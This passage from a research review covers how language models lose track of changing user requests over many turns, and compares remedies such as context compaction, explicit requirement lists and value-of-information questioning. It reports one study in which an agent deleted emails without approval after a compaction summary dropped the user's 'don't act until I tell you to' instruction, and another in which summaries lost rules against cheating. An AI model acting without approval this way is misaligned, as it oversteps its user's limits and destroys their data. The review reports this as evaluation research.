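| Two task switches | 87.5% | 65% | 62% | 82% |
| All six changes | 80.5% | 71% | 57% | 80% |

GPT 5.5 solved almost all the school maths problems when each was given in a single message, but got nearly one in five wrong after all six changes. Its results in software repair fell much less, from 43 correct repairs out of 50 to 40. Gemini 3.1 Pro made only one fewer correct repair.

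Three other models, GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3, scored zero on software repair after the six changes, although they had scored between 56 and 84 per cent from a single message. The test limited most agents to 100 tool calls per turn, and Tack and colleagues report that several, including GPT 5.1, reached this limit. These agents used nearly all their calls to search and read, and fewer than four in a hundred to run or edit code. At least some of the zeros therefore reflect the call limit and are poor evidence that the agent misunderstood the request. DeepSeek V3.2 still scored 76 per cent after the changes, but the researchers had doubled its limit because it often ran out of calls.

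Tack and colleagues conclude that task switches are consistently the hardest kind of change. Their figures for maths and database queries support this, but in document search, reveals lowered GPT 5.5's score far more than switches did. In software repair, the two had about the same effect. Each test contained between 50 and 200 problems, so gaps of a few points may be due to chance. GPT 5.5 even repaired two more programs after two revisions than from a single message.

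It makes sense that switches are difficult, because the assistant has to keep the details that still matter and drop the rest, whereas a revision replaces only one value. To see whether models lose track of the user's intent at a switch, the researchers asked GPT 5.1 to state the current intent at the end of each turn in the maths conversations. A second model judged whether each answer was right.

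| Kind of change | Correct with one change | Correct with two changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal | 99% | 98% |
| Revision | 98% | 96% |
| Task switch | 89% | 82% |

GPT 5.1 followed reveals and revisions almost perfectly and made most of its tracking errors when the task switched. Its accuracy on the maths problems roughly matched this pattern, at 87 per cent after two switches and about 97 per cent after two reveals or two revisions.

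At least in maths, scores fell because the request changed more often, not because the conversation was longer. GPT 5.1 scored 87.0 per cent in four-turn conversations with one change of each kind. It scored 87.5 per cent when the simulated user sent three more messages that only repeated earlier ones, and 82.0 per cent when the three extra messages made another change of each kind.

### Requirements that no longer apply

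A wrong final answer alone isn't enough to tell whether an old requirement caused it. Zhang and colleagues built the IntentFlux benchmark, based on their add, delete and replace scheme, so that following a stale requirement would affect the score. The simulated user gives a plausible value and later replaces it, or adds a plausible requirement and later withdraws it. The researchers kept a withdrawn requirement in the benchmark only if obeying it would change the score.

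They tested eight models on 125 tasks: Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GLM 5.2, GPT-5.4, HY3, Qwen3.6 Plus and Qwen3.5-122B. At the hardest level, the share of fully correct answers was 34 to 45 percentage points lower than when the model received the final request in a single message. These gaps understate the effect because 42 of the tasks are captions and summaries, which rarely if ever earn full marks. Gemini 3.5 Flash got none of those 42 fully right in either condition. On the other 83 tasks, it got 79 fully right when it received the request in a single message and 33 at the hardest level.

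The hardest conversations were also long, averaging 37 turns in a larger trial, so the team ran a control of equal length in which nothing changed. With partial credit, Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.778 when given a single message, 0.734 in the control and 0.469 in the conversations with revisions, so length alone explains little of the overall loss.

The control does not isolate the effect of the revisions, however, because the user gives the complete request in the first message and then confirms that nothing has changed, whereas in the other conversations the user also reveals the request gradually. The difference of 0.265 therefore combines the effect of changing one's mind with the effect of gradual disclosure that Laban and colleagues had already found. Maths is an exception to the overall pattern, with 14 of 21 problems correct in both the control and the revised conversations, against 20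 from a single message. Zhang and colleagues put this down to the model committing to an answer too early.

Function calling seems to show the opposite trend. As the number of stale requirements grew, Gemini 3.5 Flash's score on these tasks in the larger trial rose from 0.657 to 0.705. The difference is only five tasks in 105, and it compares easier conversations with harder ones. Compared with a single message, the same model still lost six to nine of the 21 function-calling tasks in the main test, depending on the level. A common error was to put the new value in the wrong argument of the call. A record of the latest values would not prevent this unless it also stored what each value was for.

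People also consider a change and then decide against it, in which case the assistant only has to ignore the suggestion. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 414 tasks from the split-instruction experiment. In one, a chef buys four 50-pound bags of onions at $1.50 a pound, for a total of $300. Partway through, the user suggests two bags instead. The answer becomes $150 if the user then accepts the change and stays $300 if they reject it. In another version, the user only asks two questions about the number of bags, such as why it matters.

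| Version of the task | Average accuracy, eight models |
|---|---|
| Full task in a single message | 91.7% |
| Task split over several turns | 55.4% |
| Split, with two questions from the user | 51.0% |
| Split, with a change accepted | 49.9% |
| Split, with a change rejected | 47.4% |

Most of the loss came from splitting the task. A rejected change lowered scores by another eight points, more than an accepted one did, although it should have had no effect. About half of that drop may be due to the extra talk, since two harmless questions lowered scores by over four points. But the suggestion itself also caused errors. Among answers that were right without the suggestion and wrong after the user rejected it, Chen and colleagues found the rejected content in 60 per cent. In one problem, the user turned down a pay rate of $0.90 per task in favour of the original $0.80, but GPT-5.6 Luna used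 $0.90 anyway and answered $8 instead of $6.

The check for rejected content covers explanations and code comments, so it may flag an answer that mentions the old value without relying on it. Still, even without a conversation, accuracy was 7.5 points lower when a single message contained the full task, a suggested change and its rejection than when it contained the task alone.

Models can also lose requests that still stand. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) tested five voice assistants whose users changed their requests while the assistants were waiting for results from their tools. The assistants delivered all the required results 80 per cent of the time when the user changed nothing, 74 per cent when the user withdrew a task and 59 per cent when the user added one. Three of the assistants always reported the result of the added task but did not always deliver all the others, so a rule that gives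 priority to the newest message would not fix this.

### Missing information or unused information

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the split-instruction result is not a failure of ability at all. They divide the work into inference, or finding out what the user wants, and execution, or doing it. With C for the conversation, I for an intent and R for the reply, the formula is:

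P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

The sum runs over every intent the user might have. Suppose, for illustration, that a model reads the snowball problem correctly 60 per cent of the time, solves it in 95 per cent of those cases, and never solves it otherwise. It will be correct 0.6 × 0.95 = 57 per cent of the time, and nearly all its errors will come from inferring the wrong intent.

The rest of the conversation probably still affects a model's work after the model has the right intent, although the formula assumes it doesn't. In one of the IntentFlux experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a model that received the exact final requirements at the end of a revised conversation still scored only 0.549, compared with 0.778 from a single message.

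Liu and colleagues then make the stronger claim that neither scale nor better training alone can close the gap. They argue that users leave out details needed to identify their intent, so a larger model can only get better at guessing what the average user wants. This is correct for a value the user never gives, and is essentially Peng's theorem. It also holds early in a split conversation, before the user has given all the pieces.

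It can't explain the wrong answers at the end, because by then the user has supplied every piece. Let H(I | X) be the uncertainty about the intent that remains, on average, for an ideal reader who has seen X. Let U be all the user's messages and A all the assistant's replies. Then:

H(I | U, A) ≤ H(I | U)

Extra text never makes an ideal reader less certain on average, because such a reader can ignore whatever isn't useful. In the control that put all the pieces in one message, the models did nearly as well as they did with the original instruction, which indicates that H(I | U) is small. The assistant's earlier replies may mislead a real model, but they don't remove anything the user said. Liu and colleagues treat a model's failure to work out the intent as though the intent were missing from the conversation.

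Later in the same paper, they concede that the model in these tests "usually has access to the raw information" but fails to apply it. Their remedy also implies that the information was there. A second model uses general rules drawn from other examples to rewrite the conversation as one complete request, which raises average scores by 20 to 24 points. General rules could not have supplied the details of a particular problem, so the second model must have taken them from the conversation.

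Another experiment suggests that the assistant's own replies cause much of the loss in accuracy. In *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations*, leaving those replies out of the context raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 25 points in maths and 58 in code, but these gains are inflated because the experiment used cases the model usually failed.

The models that Laban and colleagues tested lost 39 per cent of their scores on average, and between 34 and 50 per cent individually. Liu and colleagues support their claim about scale by calling the relative drop "remarkably constant" at about 60 per cent, but that is roughly the share the models kept. The losses also varied widely between tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 16 per cent of its score on code and 65 per cent on tool calls. We would not expect such variation if the drop came from a fixed distance between real users and an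 imagined average user.

The results from Tack and colleagues vary even more. The relative drop ranges from 5.5 per cent for Kimi K2.6 to 70.6 per cent for Mistral Large 3 in document search, and from 4.0 to 30.3 per cent in database queries. It is fairly steady only in maths, at between 16 and 23 per cent. These conversations include revisions and switches, so they don't repeat the original experiment exactly, but the results give little support to the idea that the drop is constant.

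The design of the test also matters. Both studies tested GPT-5.2 on problems from the same collection of school maths. Its score fell from 94.5 to 69.6 per cent when Liu and colleagues only split the problems up, and from 99.0 to 83.0 per cent when Tack and colleagues also revised them and switched tasks. The drop was smaller in the second test, even though that test should be harder. One possible reason is that its simulated user mostly used fixed templates that preserve every value exactly, while the user in the first test gave short, casual messages.

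### Newer models and further training

The fairest test of progress is to give newer models the original split instructions. The tasks used by Chen and colleagues come close to that, but they simulated the user with a different model and marked only the final answer, which is stricter than counting the best attempt. The table compares three recent models with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model also used in the original experiment. Each cell gives the score from a single message, then the score with the task split over several turns.

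| Model | Code | Database queries | Function calls | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 → 25 | 79 → 22 | 93 → 56 | 76 → 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96 → 93 | 94 → 43 | 87 → 41 | 95 → 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98 → 95 | 93 → 36 | 94 → 38 | 98 → 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97 → 88 | 94 → 42 | 95 → 51 | 95 → 65 |

On code, the gap has almost closed for two of the newer models. In the original experiment, even GPT-4.1, which had the best score on split code, fell from 96.6 to 72.6 per cent. The newer models received no extra information about the user, so their improvement contradicts the claim that better models can't help. Chen and colleagues suggest that it may come from recent work on coding assistants, which have to deal with long exchanges. But the improvement is fragile in places. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 88 to 58 per cent on split code when the user asked two questions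 that didn't change the request.

The other three columns show much less progress. In function calls, the small and much older Llama model beat all three newer ones once the task was split. This is hard to explain by a lack of ability alone. The newer models may be following a different convention, such as issuing only the calls that the latest message requires, whereas the final answer must contain all the calls to be marked correct. In a real conversation, repeating an earlier call could be a mistake.

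OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models than any in these experiments, so the scores don't show how well the best current assistants perform. Model size seems to matter somewhat. When Tack and colleagues compared three sizes of GPT 5.4 on maths, all three scored about equally well when the request came in a single message, but the smallest model's score fell much more when the request changed. Extra reasoning made almost no difference. After the six changes, GPT 5.1 scored 82 per cent with it and 83 per cent without it.

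Training on conversations has helped more clearly. *Found in Conversation* (2026) had models learn from their own performance on complete instructions, and recovered 75 to 100 per cent of the loss on maths problems split across messages. *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to keep a short running memory in place of the growing conversation. Even when given the full conversation, these models did better than baselines that relied on the full history. Tack and colleagues rewarded a small model, Qwen3-4B, for correct final answers in conversations with changing requests. In fewer than 50 training steps, its score in such conversations rose from 64 to 76 per cent, with no loss on single messages.

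All these methods train the model to use what the user has already said. Most of the evidence for them comes from simulated conversations much like the ones used for training, and an average improvement can hide a failure on one kind of change. Chen and colleagues trained four models to answer a full conversation as they would answer the equivalent single message, which raised the models' average accuracy by 10.8 points. But on maths problems with a rejected change, the accuracy of one model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 38 to 23 per cent.

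## Keeping a record of what the user currently wants

A model can get the final answer wrong even when the conversation contains everything it needs. One remedy is to work out what the user currently wants in a separate step and give the model the result before it answers. The table lists six ways to do this, from least to most demanding.

| Method | What it costs | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
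| Remind the model to reread | a sentence per message and a longer reply | the model lists the wrong conditions, then follows them |
| Restate the full current request | effort from the user, or a program that already knows the request | the answer still mixes in old details |
| Summarise the history | a model call per summary, though later turns become cheaper | the work continues smoothly without a rule the user set earlier |
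| Have a second model rewrite the request | a model call per message | a good answer to a slightly different request |
| Keep an explicit list of active requirements | one or more model calls per message | one missed edit affects every later answer, but anyone can find it by reading the list |
| Train the model to keep the list itself | training data, computing and some accuracy on ordinary prompts | a correct list, followed by an answer that ignores it |

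### Reminding and restating

Tack and colleagues tested the two simplest methods, a reminder and a restatement, on database queries with GPT 5.5. For the reminder, they added a fixed sentence to every message after the first, telling the model to list all the conditions that apply before answering. For the restatement, a program listed the conditions for the model. For example, when the simulated user said "Hold on, instead of listing them, I want the count", the program added that the goal was to count customers who are female, were born before 1950 and live in the Sokolov district.

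Both methods helped. After two task switches, the restatement raised accuracy from 65 to 75 per cent, compared with the 80 per cent that GPT 5.5 scored from a single message. However, the program could restate the request perfectly only because it had planned the conversation, and in real use only the user could restate it that well.

Restating the request also raised an agent's partial-credit score in a test by Zhang and colleagues, in which the agent handled deliveries and travel bookings. The score was 0.594 when the request had changed along the way, 0.720 when the user also repeated the final request in full at the end, and 0.697 when the request never changed. But the agent fully completed only 19 per cent of the tasks in each case.

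Having a small model list the current rules as a reminder before it answers can make it follow fewer of them. In *StateWise*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) told Llama 3.1 8B to write down the formatting rules in force before each answer, and the share of active rules it followed fell from 79 to 59 per cent. Its list was exactly right 0.3 per cent of the time. The lists left out some rules and included others that had never been given, but they never included a withdrawn rule.

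### Summaries that keep too much or too little

Long conversations have to be shortened because a model can take in only a limited amount of text. Many agents use context compaction, in which a model summarises the conversation when it nears the limit and the agent continues from the summary. The tests give little support for relying on this summary to keep track of what the user wants. On the IntentFlux tasks, Zhang and colleagues measured an average score of 0.367 with the plain conversation, 0.354 with a rolling summary and 0.392 with a two-stage form of compaction.

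One problem is that a summary can be accurate and still preserve a dead requirement. Suppose a user wants a vegan dinner for four in Brooklyn. The assistant finds three vegan restaurants, notices that their kitchens close early and proposes six o'clock. The user then drops the vegan requirement. A faithful summary might read:

> The user wants dinner for four in Brooklyn. They asked for vegan food but later withdrew the request. Three restaurants are on the shortlist, and dinner is planned for six o'clock.

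Every sentence in the summary is true, but the shortlist contains only vegan restaurants, and the assistant chose six o'clock only because of those restaurants' closing times. An agent that continues from this summary may well book a vegan restaurant at six, even though the summary includes the fact that the user withdrew the vegan requirement.

Conversely, a summary can leave out a requirement that still applies. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". They ran the task 20 times and continued each run in five separate sessions, each with a different message, for a total of 100. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the instruction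 and in 2 of the other 25. Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13.

In a larger test, Wang and colleagues added one standing instruction to long conversations, most about 100,000 tokens (word fragments) long. On average, the summaries kept 17 per cent of these instructions. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found a figure of 81 per cent for 269 instructions from real coding sessions. Wang and colleagues used mostly smaller models and placed each instruction in unrelated material, where it may have looked unimportant, but the two tests differ in too many ways to explain the gap with confidence.

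The average of 81 per cent combines very different results for different kinds of instruction. The summaries lost 6 per cent of instructions about what to build, but 36 per cent of those about how to work and 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover instructions about what to build from its own files, but one like "don't touch the login code" may exist only in the conversation.

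Salle and colleagues also gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing from the first summary and two from the tenth, because each summary drew on the one before. Rules were lost even though the summarising prompt included an instruction to keep constraints. For two of the models, summarising more often made little difference to task scores, so a builder who watches only those scores would not notice the missing rules.

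### Rewriting the request

Liu and colleagues use a second model, which they call the mediator, to rewrite the conversation as a request. The assistant answers this request without seeing the conversation.

Another model writes the mediator's general rules by comparing failed conversations with successful single-message versions of the same tasks, using five examples of each kind of task. Under one rule, the mediator collects every number and detail from the user's messages and ignores the assistant's replies.

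| Model | Request split over several turns | With the mediator | Single message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.6% | 73.9% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.5% | 72.6% | 92.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 60.8% | 81.9% | 94.7% |

The mediator closed between 55 and 62 per cent of the gap. It helped most with tool calls, where scores rose by 40 to 46 points, and least with maths, where they rose by 7.5 to 13. For GPT-4o-mini, a plain summary raised the average to only 54.7 per cent, and a memory system that stored and retrieved facts raised it to 56.5. Assembling the facts into a request evidently helped more than supplying the facts alone.

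These users only added details, though. A mediator that collects every detail from the user's messages could also include requirements the user has since dropped. The rule about ignoring the assistant's replies suits self-contained maths problems, but it would fail on "book the second one", which makes sense only alongside the assistant's list. Since the assistant sees only the rewritten request, it can't notice the mediator's mistakes.

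### An explicit list of active requirements

A builder can also store the requirements separately and update them after each message. Wang and colleagues did this for standing instructions. A small model reads only the user's messages and copies any standing instruction into a list, which the system adds to the end of each summary. This preserved 90 to 95 per cent of the instructions in their three main settings. On two-option questions that tested whether a model would obey the instructions, accuracy rose from about 54 per cent to between 93 and 96 per cent. Processing a chat with 257 user messages took about 13 seconds in total.

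As Wang and colleagues describe it, the list only grows, so it would keep an instruction after the user had withdrawn it. StateForge, a system by Zhang and colleagues, also removes items. They call this state folding, and it works as follows:

1. After each user message, a model called the tracker adds, deletes or replaces items on the list.
2. The tracker also removes any conclusion that rested on a deleted or replaced item. To make this possible, the list separates what the user asked for from what the assistant concluded.
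3. The system inserts the list between the old conversation and the newest message, close to where the model starts writing.
4. A second tracker records the required output format. A final check compares the answer with it and can trigger another attempt.

In the dinner example, withdrawing "vegan" would also remove the shortlist and the six o'clock booking. "Brooklyn" and "four people" would stay, and the assistant would have to search again.

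Zhang and colleagues measured how much keeping a record of what the user currently wants helps Qwen3.5-122B on the 125 IntentFlux tasks. The model scored 0.778 with a single message and 0.367 with the plain conversation, a gap of 0.411.

| What the model received | Average score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | 0.367 | 0% |
| The conversation and StateForge's list | 0.467 | 24% |
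| The conversation and the true final requirements | 0.549 | 44% |
| The final request in a single message | 0.778 | 100% |

Better tracking could therefore add at most 0.082 to StateForge's score in this set-up. A perfect record still leaves a gap of 0.229, probably in large part because the old conversation stays in the model's context.

A further step is to give the model only the list, without the conversation. Zhu (2026), in *Dead text or binding clause?*, tested this on programming tasks in which the user asked for several extra functions and later withdrew one. Qwen3-8B still included the withdrawn function 1 per cent of the time when the user had asked for two, and 40 per cent of the time when the user had asked for eight. Zhu's system compiles the active requirements into a fresh specification, which cut this error by 19 percentage points compared with checking each program and retrying.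 Delivering an answer cost about one and a half times as much. The stronger models tested never made the error, so the system could not improve their results on that measure. Removing the conversation also carries a risk, because the model can't see anything the list leaves out.

The evidence that StateForge's explicit list matters is weak. In a second run, Zhang and colleagues compared it with two simpler recaps that used the same number of model calls and the same amount of text. StateForge scored 0.428 and the recaps scored 0.441 and 0.403, differences small enough to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown the list to be better than a matched recap. The dinner example gives a good reason to remove dependent conclusions, but they didn't test that step on its own. Much of StateForge's gain may come just from using extra model calls to work out what the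 user wants.

A bad list can be worse than none. With a tracker of 2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the system scored 0.156, while the model without a list had scored 0.367 in the first run. With a 9-billion-parameter tracker, the system scored 0.399, which is statistically indistinguishable from its 0.428 with the 122-billion-parameter tracker. Training can also make up for a tracker's small size. In a somewhat different test procedure, a 2-billion-parameter tracker improved from 0.266 to 0.445 after one round of learning from a teacher model's corrections to the tracker's output.

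It seems safer to keep withdrawn items in storage, where a person can check them, and out of the text the model reads. When Varshney and Yadav gave Llama 3.1 8B a perfect list of the rules in force, it followed 15 per cent of the withdrawn rules, compared with 13 per cent when it had no list. When the list also named the withdrawn rules under a "do not follow" heading, it followed 38 per cent of them. Zhu found that a one-sentence note about a withdrawal reduced errors, but only by about a third as much as the fresh specification did.

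Some changes are temporary. *When Instructions Change* (Yang, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants results as a table but says to skip the table "this once". If the tracker deletes the table rule, the next answer will be wrong. Yang's scheme sets the rule aside and restores it after one turn. It can also keep a rule inactive until its condition is met, such as a rule to add a risk note whenever a price comes up.

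### Training the model to keep the list

Yang trained three Qwen3 models to list the current instructions at the start of their reasoning, rewarding them for an accurate list and for an answer that followed it. Over 30 turns of changing instructions, the original models' rate of meeting every requirement fell by 16 to 33 points, compared with about 3 for the trained models. Average scores across five benchmarks rose by 6.4 points for the smallest model and 12.7 for the largest. The smallest model improved almost as much on single prompts as in conversations, so its training may have improved general instruction following more than the tracking of changes.

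A model can list the user's current rules accurately and still follow withdrawn ones. When Varshney and Yadav first trained Llama 3.1 8B to track formatting rules, it wrote the exact list 92 per cent of the time on kinds of rule it had seen in training. Yet the share of withdrawn rules it still followed rose from 11 to 26 per cent. The training had discarded examples with this error, so the model had never learned to avoid it. They then trained the model on pairs of its own answers to prefer the correct answer in each pair. In most pairs, the other answer followed a withdrawn rule. The error rate fell to 4 per cent, while the lists stayed about as accurate as before. On a test that included unfamiliar kinds of rule, the error rate was 9 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for the original model.

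The training lowered the model's score on a standard test of single-prompt instructions from 72.5 to 66.0 per cent. Averaging the trained model's parameters with the original's raised the score to 70.6 per cent, but the model then followed withdrawn rules about as often as it had before this training.

Zhang and colleagues used a larger model and saw a smaller drop on single messages. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model on examples of reasoning in which a teacher model updates the user's requirements step by step. The model had no separate tracker, yet its score in conversations where the user's requirements change rose from 0.296 to 0.461, while its score on single messages fell from 0.745 to 0.718. If these figures carried over to real use, the training would raise the average score once more than about 14 per cent of requests came in conversations like these, since 0.027 / (0.165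 + 0.027) ≈ 0.14. The test conversations contain planted changes of mind, so the gain per real conversation is probably smaller and the break-even share higher.

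## Deciding when to ask the user and what to ask

Even a perfect record of the conversation contains only what the user has said. If a request leaves something out or gets something wrong, the assistant has to guess, look for the answer elsewhere or ask. Every question takes the user's time, and some questions can't fix the problem.

### What can be wrong with a request

*Drift-Bench* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts faulty requests into four kinds, drawing on theories of how people cooperate in conversation. The table applies this scheme to the restaurant example.

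| Fault | User's message | Problem | A useful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Eight people are coming on Friday and my oven is broken" | The user may want a restaurant, a delivery or a repair | "Shall I find a restaurant, or would you rather have food delivered?" |
| Premise | "Move our booking to ten o'clock" | The kitchen closes at nine | "They close at nine. Is eight all right, or shall I look elsewhere?" |
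| Parameter | "Book a table for Friday" | The party size and time are missing | "For how many people, and at what time?" |
| Wording | "Book the place by the park" | Two restaurants on the list are by a park | "The one by Prospect Park or the one by Fort Greene Park?" |

Bao and colleagues added these faults to tasks that at least two of three trial models had completed from a clear request, then tested seven models on the faulty versions. On tasks with operating systems and databases, each kind of fault lowered the average score by roughly 40 to 50 per cent. Letting the agents ask questions recovered about 20 percentage points for parameter faults and 15 for unclear wording, but only 8 or 9 for faults in the goal or the premise. This makes sense because a missing party size makes it fairly obvious what to ask, while "move our booking to ten o'clock" gives the agent no reason to ask whether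 the kitchen will be open.

On tasks that call outside services, the option to ask the user made agents perform worse, by 25 points on average when the wording was unclear. Bao and colleagues found that some agents stopped following the strict format the services require once they could also talk to the user. Others gave up after a confusing error message. Asking could also recover little, because unclear wording had caused only a small loss on these tasks. The paper reports an average loss of 12.6 per cent, but that figure counts three models' gains as losses. With the signs corrected, the loss is 6.8 per cent.

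A request can be clear and complete but rest on a false premise. *XYBench*, which the research institute Ai2 released in November 2026, contains 8,115 questions from people (or written as if by people) who want help with an approach that won't achieve their goal. In one, the user wants a thicker frosting because theirs won't stay on the cupcakes, but the cause is that the cakes are still warm. If an assistant asked how thick the frosting should be, even a clear answer wouldn't help it solve the problem. It would do better to ask whether the cupcakes had cooled.

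The most informative results come from 1,557 questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow, because models wrote most of the other questions based on how-to guides. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, mentioned a fix for the underlying problem in 59 to 71 per cent of their answers, compared with 67 per cent for the top human answers. But the models made that fix the main subject in only 35 to 41 per cent of their answers, compared with 55 per cent for the human ones. The comparison favours the humans somewhat, since Ai2 used the highest-rated human answers to establish what the underlying problem was. Ai2 also removed questions that a literal answer would have resolved, so the benchmark can't measure how often users have such misconceptions.

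In software, the assistant can sometimes discover a false premise without asking the user. *XYEval* (2026) tests this with bug reports that include bad advice. Given the report and the correct fix, a model writes a plausible suggestion that should lead a coding agent to a fix that fails some of the tests. The agent can check the user's diagnosis against the code. Asking the user to confirm it would probably only get the same mistake again.

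### How much an answer can settle

Suppose the user wants a restaurant in one of eight districts, all equally likely. A yes-or-no answer gives the assistant at most one bit of information, enough to halve the possibilities. With k such answers, it can distinguish at most 2ᵏ possibilities, so it needs at least three questions to distinguish eight districts.

Three questions are enough only if each one splits the remaining districts evenly, as in "Is it one of these four?" The answer to "Is it Brooklyn?" will be no seven times out of eight, so that question gives only 0.54 bits on average. Going through the districts one by one takes one to seven questions, or about 4.4 on average.

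A question with m possible answers can give at most log₂ m bits, so "Which district?" can settle the matter at once if the user has a district in mind. The same arithmetic applies to the floor on errors that Mguni and colleagues derived. In the earlier example, where only 4 of the 10 bits got through, five well-chosen yes-or-no questions could, at best, supply enough information to remove the floor.

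Users' answers often give less information than the question could yield, because people say "I don't mind" or answer a different question. When Bao and colleagues varied the personality of their simulated users, agents succeeded 57 per cent of the time with users who avoided giving details, and at least 67 per cent with precise or impulsive users.

### When a question is worth its cost

Counting bits measures how uncertain the assistant is, but not how much depends on the answer. Suppose a request has two readings, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. Acting on the right reading is worth 10, asking subtracts 2, and the user's answer would settle which reading is right. The table compares a case where a wrong guess is worth −20, such as a non-refundable booking, with one where it is still worth 4 because the user can easily correct it.

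| | A wrong guess costs 20 | A wrong guess is still worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Act now on the likelier reading | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 |
| Ask, then act | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 2 = 8 |

The value of information is how much asking first improves the expected result, before subtracting the penalty for asking. It is 10 − 1 = 9 in the first case and 10 − 8.2 = 1.8 in the second. Since the penalty is 2, the assistant should ask in the first case and act without asking in the second.

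For the general formula, let b be the assistant's belief over intents and U(θ, a) the worth of action a to a user with intent θ. The best the assistant can do without asking is

V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

A question q may receive several answers y, each of which would change the belief to some b_y. The value of information is then

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) V(b_y) − V(b)

where p(y) is the probability of each answer. The assistant should ask if this exceeds the cost of the question.

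When the answer is certain to settle the matter, the formula reduces to the chance of guessing wrong multiplied by the difference between a right and a wrong result. In the first case that difference is 30, so a question that takes 2 off the result is worthwhile until the assistant is 93 per cent sure. In the second it is 6 and the limit is 67 per cent, so no single confidence threshold suits both cases. Unreliable answers make questions less valuable. If one answer in ten pointed to the wrong reading, asking in the first case would be worth 5 instead of 8, which is still more than acting at once.

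A question can also remove a lot of uncertainty without helping the assistant decide what to do. If the assistant would book the same table for a birthday as for an anniversary, it has no reason to ask which one it is.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that, if asking carries no penalty, an answer can never worsen the expected result for an assistant that has correct probabilities and always chooses the best available action. Intuitively, the assistant can always ignore the answer. The proof assumes that asking changes neither the user's intent nor the actions open to the assistant. Both assumptions can fail in practice, since a question can prompt the user to reconsider, and the agents in *Drift-Bench* became worse at using their tools when they were allowed to ask.

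### Estimating the value with a language model

A real assistant doesn't know the probabilities or the payoffs, so it has to estimate them. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, do this for tasks with a known list of possible intents, such as 100 animals in a guessing game or 15 diseases in a diagnosis:

1. A language model gives each possible intent a probability.
2. It proposes a few yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions.
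3. For each question, it predicts how a user with each intent would answer, and re-estimates the probabilities after each possible answer.
4. The system calculates how much each question would improve the final choice, and subtracts the cost of asking.
5. The assistant asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question is worth its cost.

The researchers tested this on the two guessing tasks, flight recommendations and online shopping, with different penalties per question. They compared it with asking a fixed number of questions and with asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold, choosing the best settings for both by hand. Their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In the guessing tasks, with a penalty of 0.01 per question, it scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best confidence threshold.

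Someone using Dong and colleagues' method still has to decide how much a correct diagnosis is worth relative to the user's time, although they call the method parameter-free because it has no threshold to tune. They made a diagnosis worth 10 and an animal worth 1, which is reasonable for a game. A real assistant would need these values for each user and task, and a bad choice could do as much harm as a bad threshold.

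REVOIR, the method of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, works with a few intents that a language model proposes, so it needs no such list. The model also proposes five questions. For each pair of question and intent, it simulates the user's answer, drafts the assistant's next reply, and scores that reply against the intent. The penalty for what the user has to read and write is zero up to a word limit and rises to 1, the score of a perfect reply, at twice that limit.

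The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions with several possible meanings. A language model scored each final answer from 0 to 1.

| Method | Average number of questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 |
| REVOIR, lowest word limits | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, highest word limits | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| Reduce uncertainty, lowest word limits | 2.0 | 0.526 |
| Reduce uncertainty, highest word limits | 9.1 | 0.536 |
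| Majority vote of 20 attempts | 5.6 | 0.564 |
| Model given the correct answer to rephrase | 0 | 0.619 |

Choosing questions for their value worked a little better than choosing them to reduce uncertainty, and at high word limits it needed far fewer questions. The first two questions raised REVOIR's score by 0.042, and nearly four more added only 0.016. The best result for this small model came from a much cruder method that used considerably more computing. It generated 20 possible next steps each time and followed the majority on whether to ask.

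REVOIR had its clearest advantage when users could correct a wrong answer. It then asked fewer questions and relied on corrections instead, so the total number of questions and corrections fell, while the total rose with every other method. More reasoning didn't substitute for REVOIR's calculation. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions, and its answers didn't consistently improve.

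In a second test, an agent prepared meals for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. A model trained by other researchers to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent of the preferences. REVOIR satisfied 56 per cent for unfamiliar users with about a fifth as many questions, though it also had examples of other users' preferences. Without those examples it satisfied 49.5 per cent, about the same as an agent that always asked.

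Both methods consider only one question at a time, so they can miss cases where asking several questions would help. Suppose a booking is worth 10 if the day and the branch are both right and nothing otherwise, and each has two equally likely values. Guessing both is worth 2.5 on average, and knowing one of them raises this to 5. If each question reduces the value by 3, a method that considers one question at a time won't ask, because the gain is only 2.5. But asking both questions would leave 10 − 6 = 4, which is more than the 2.5 from guessing.

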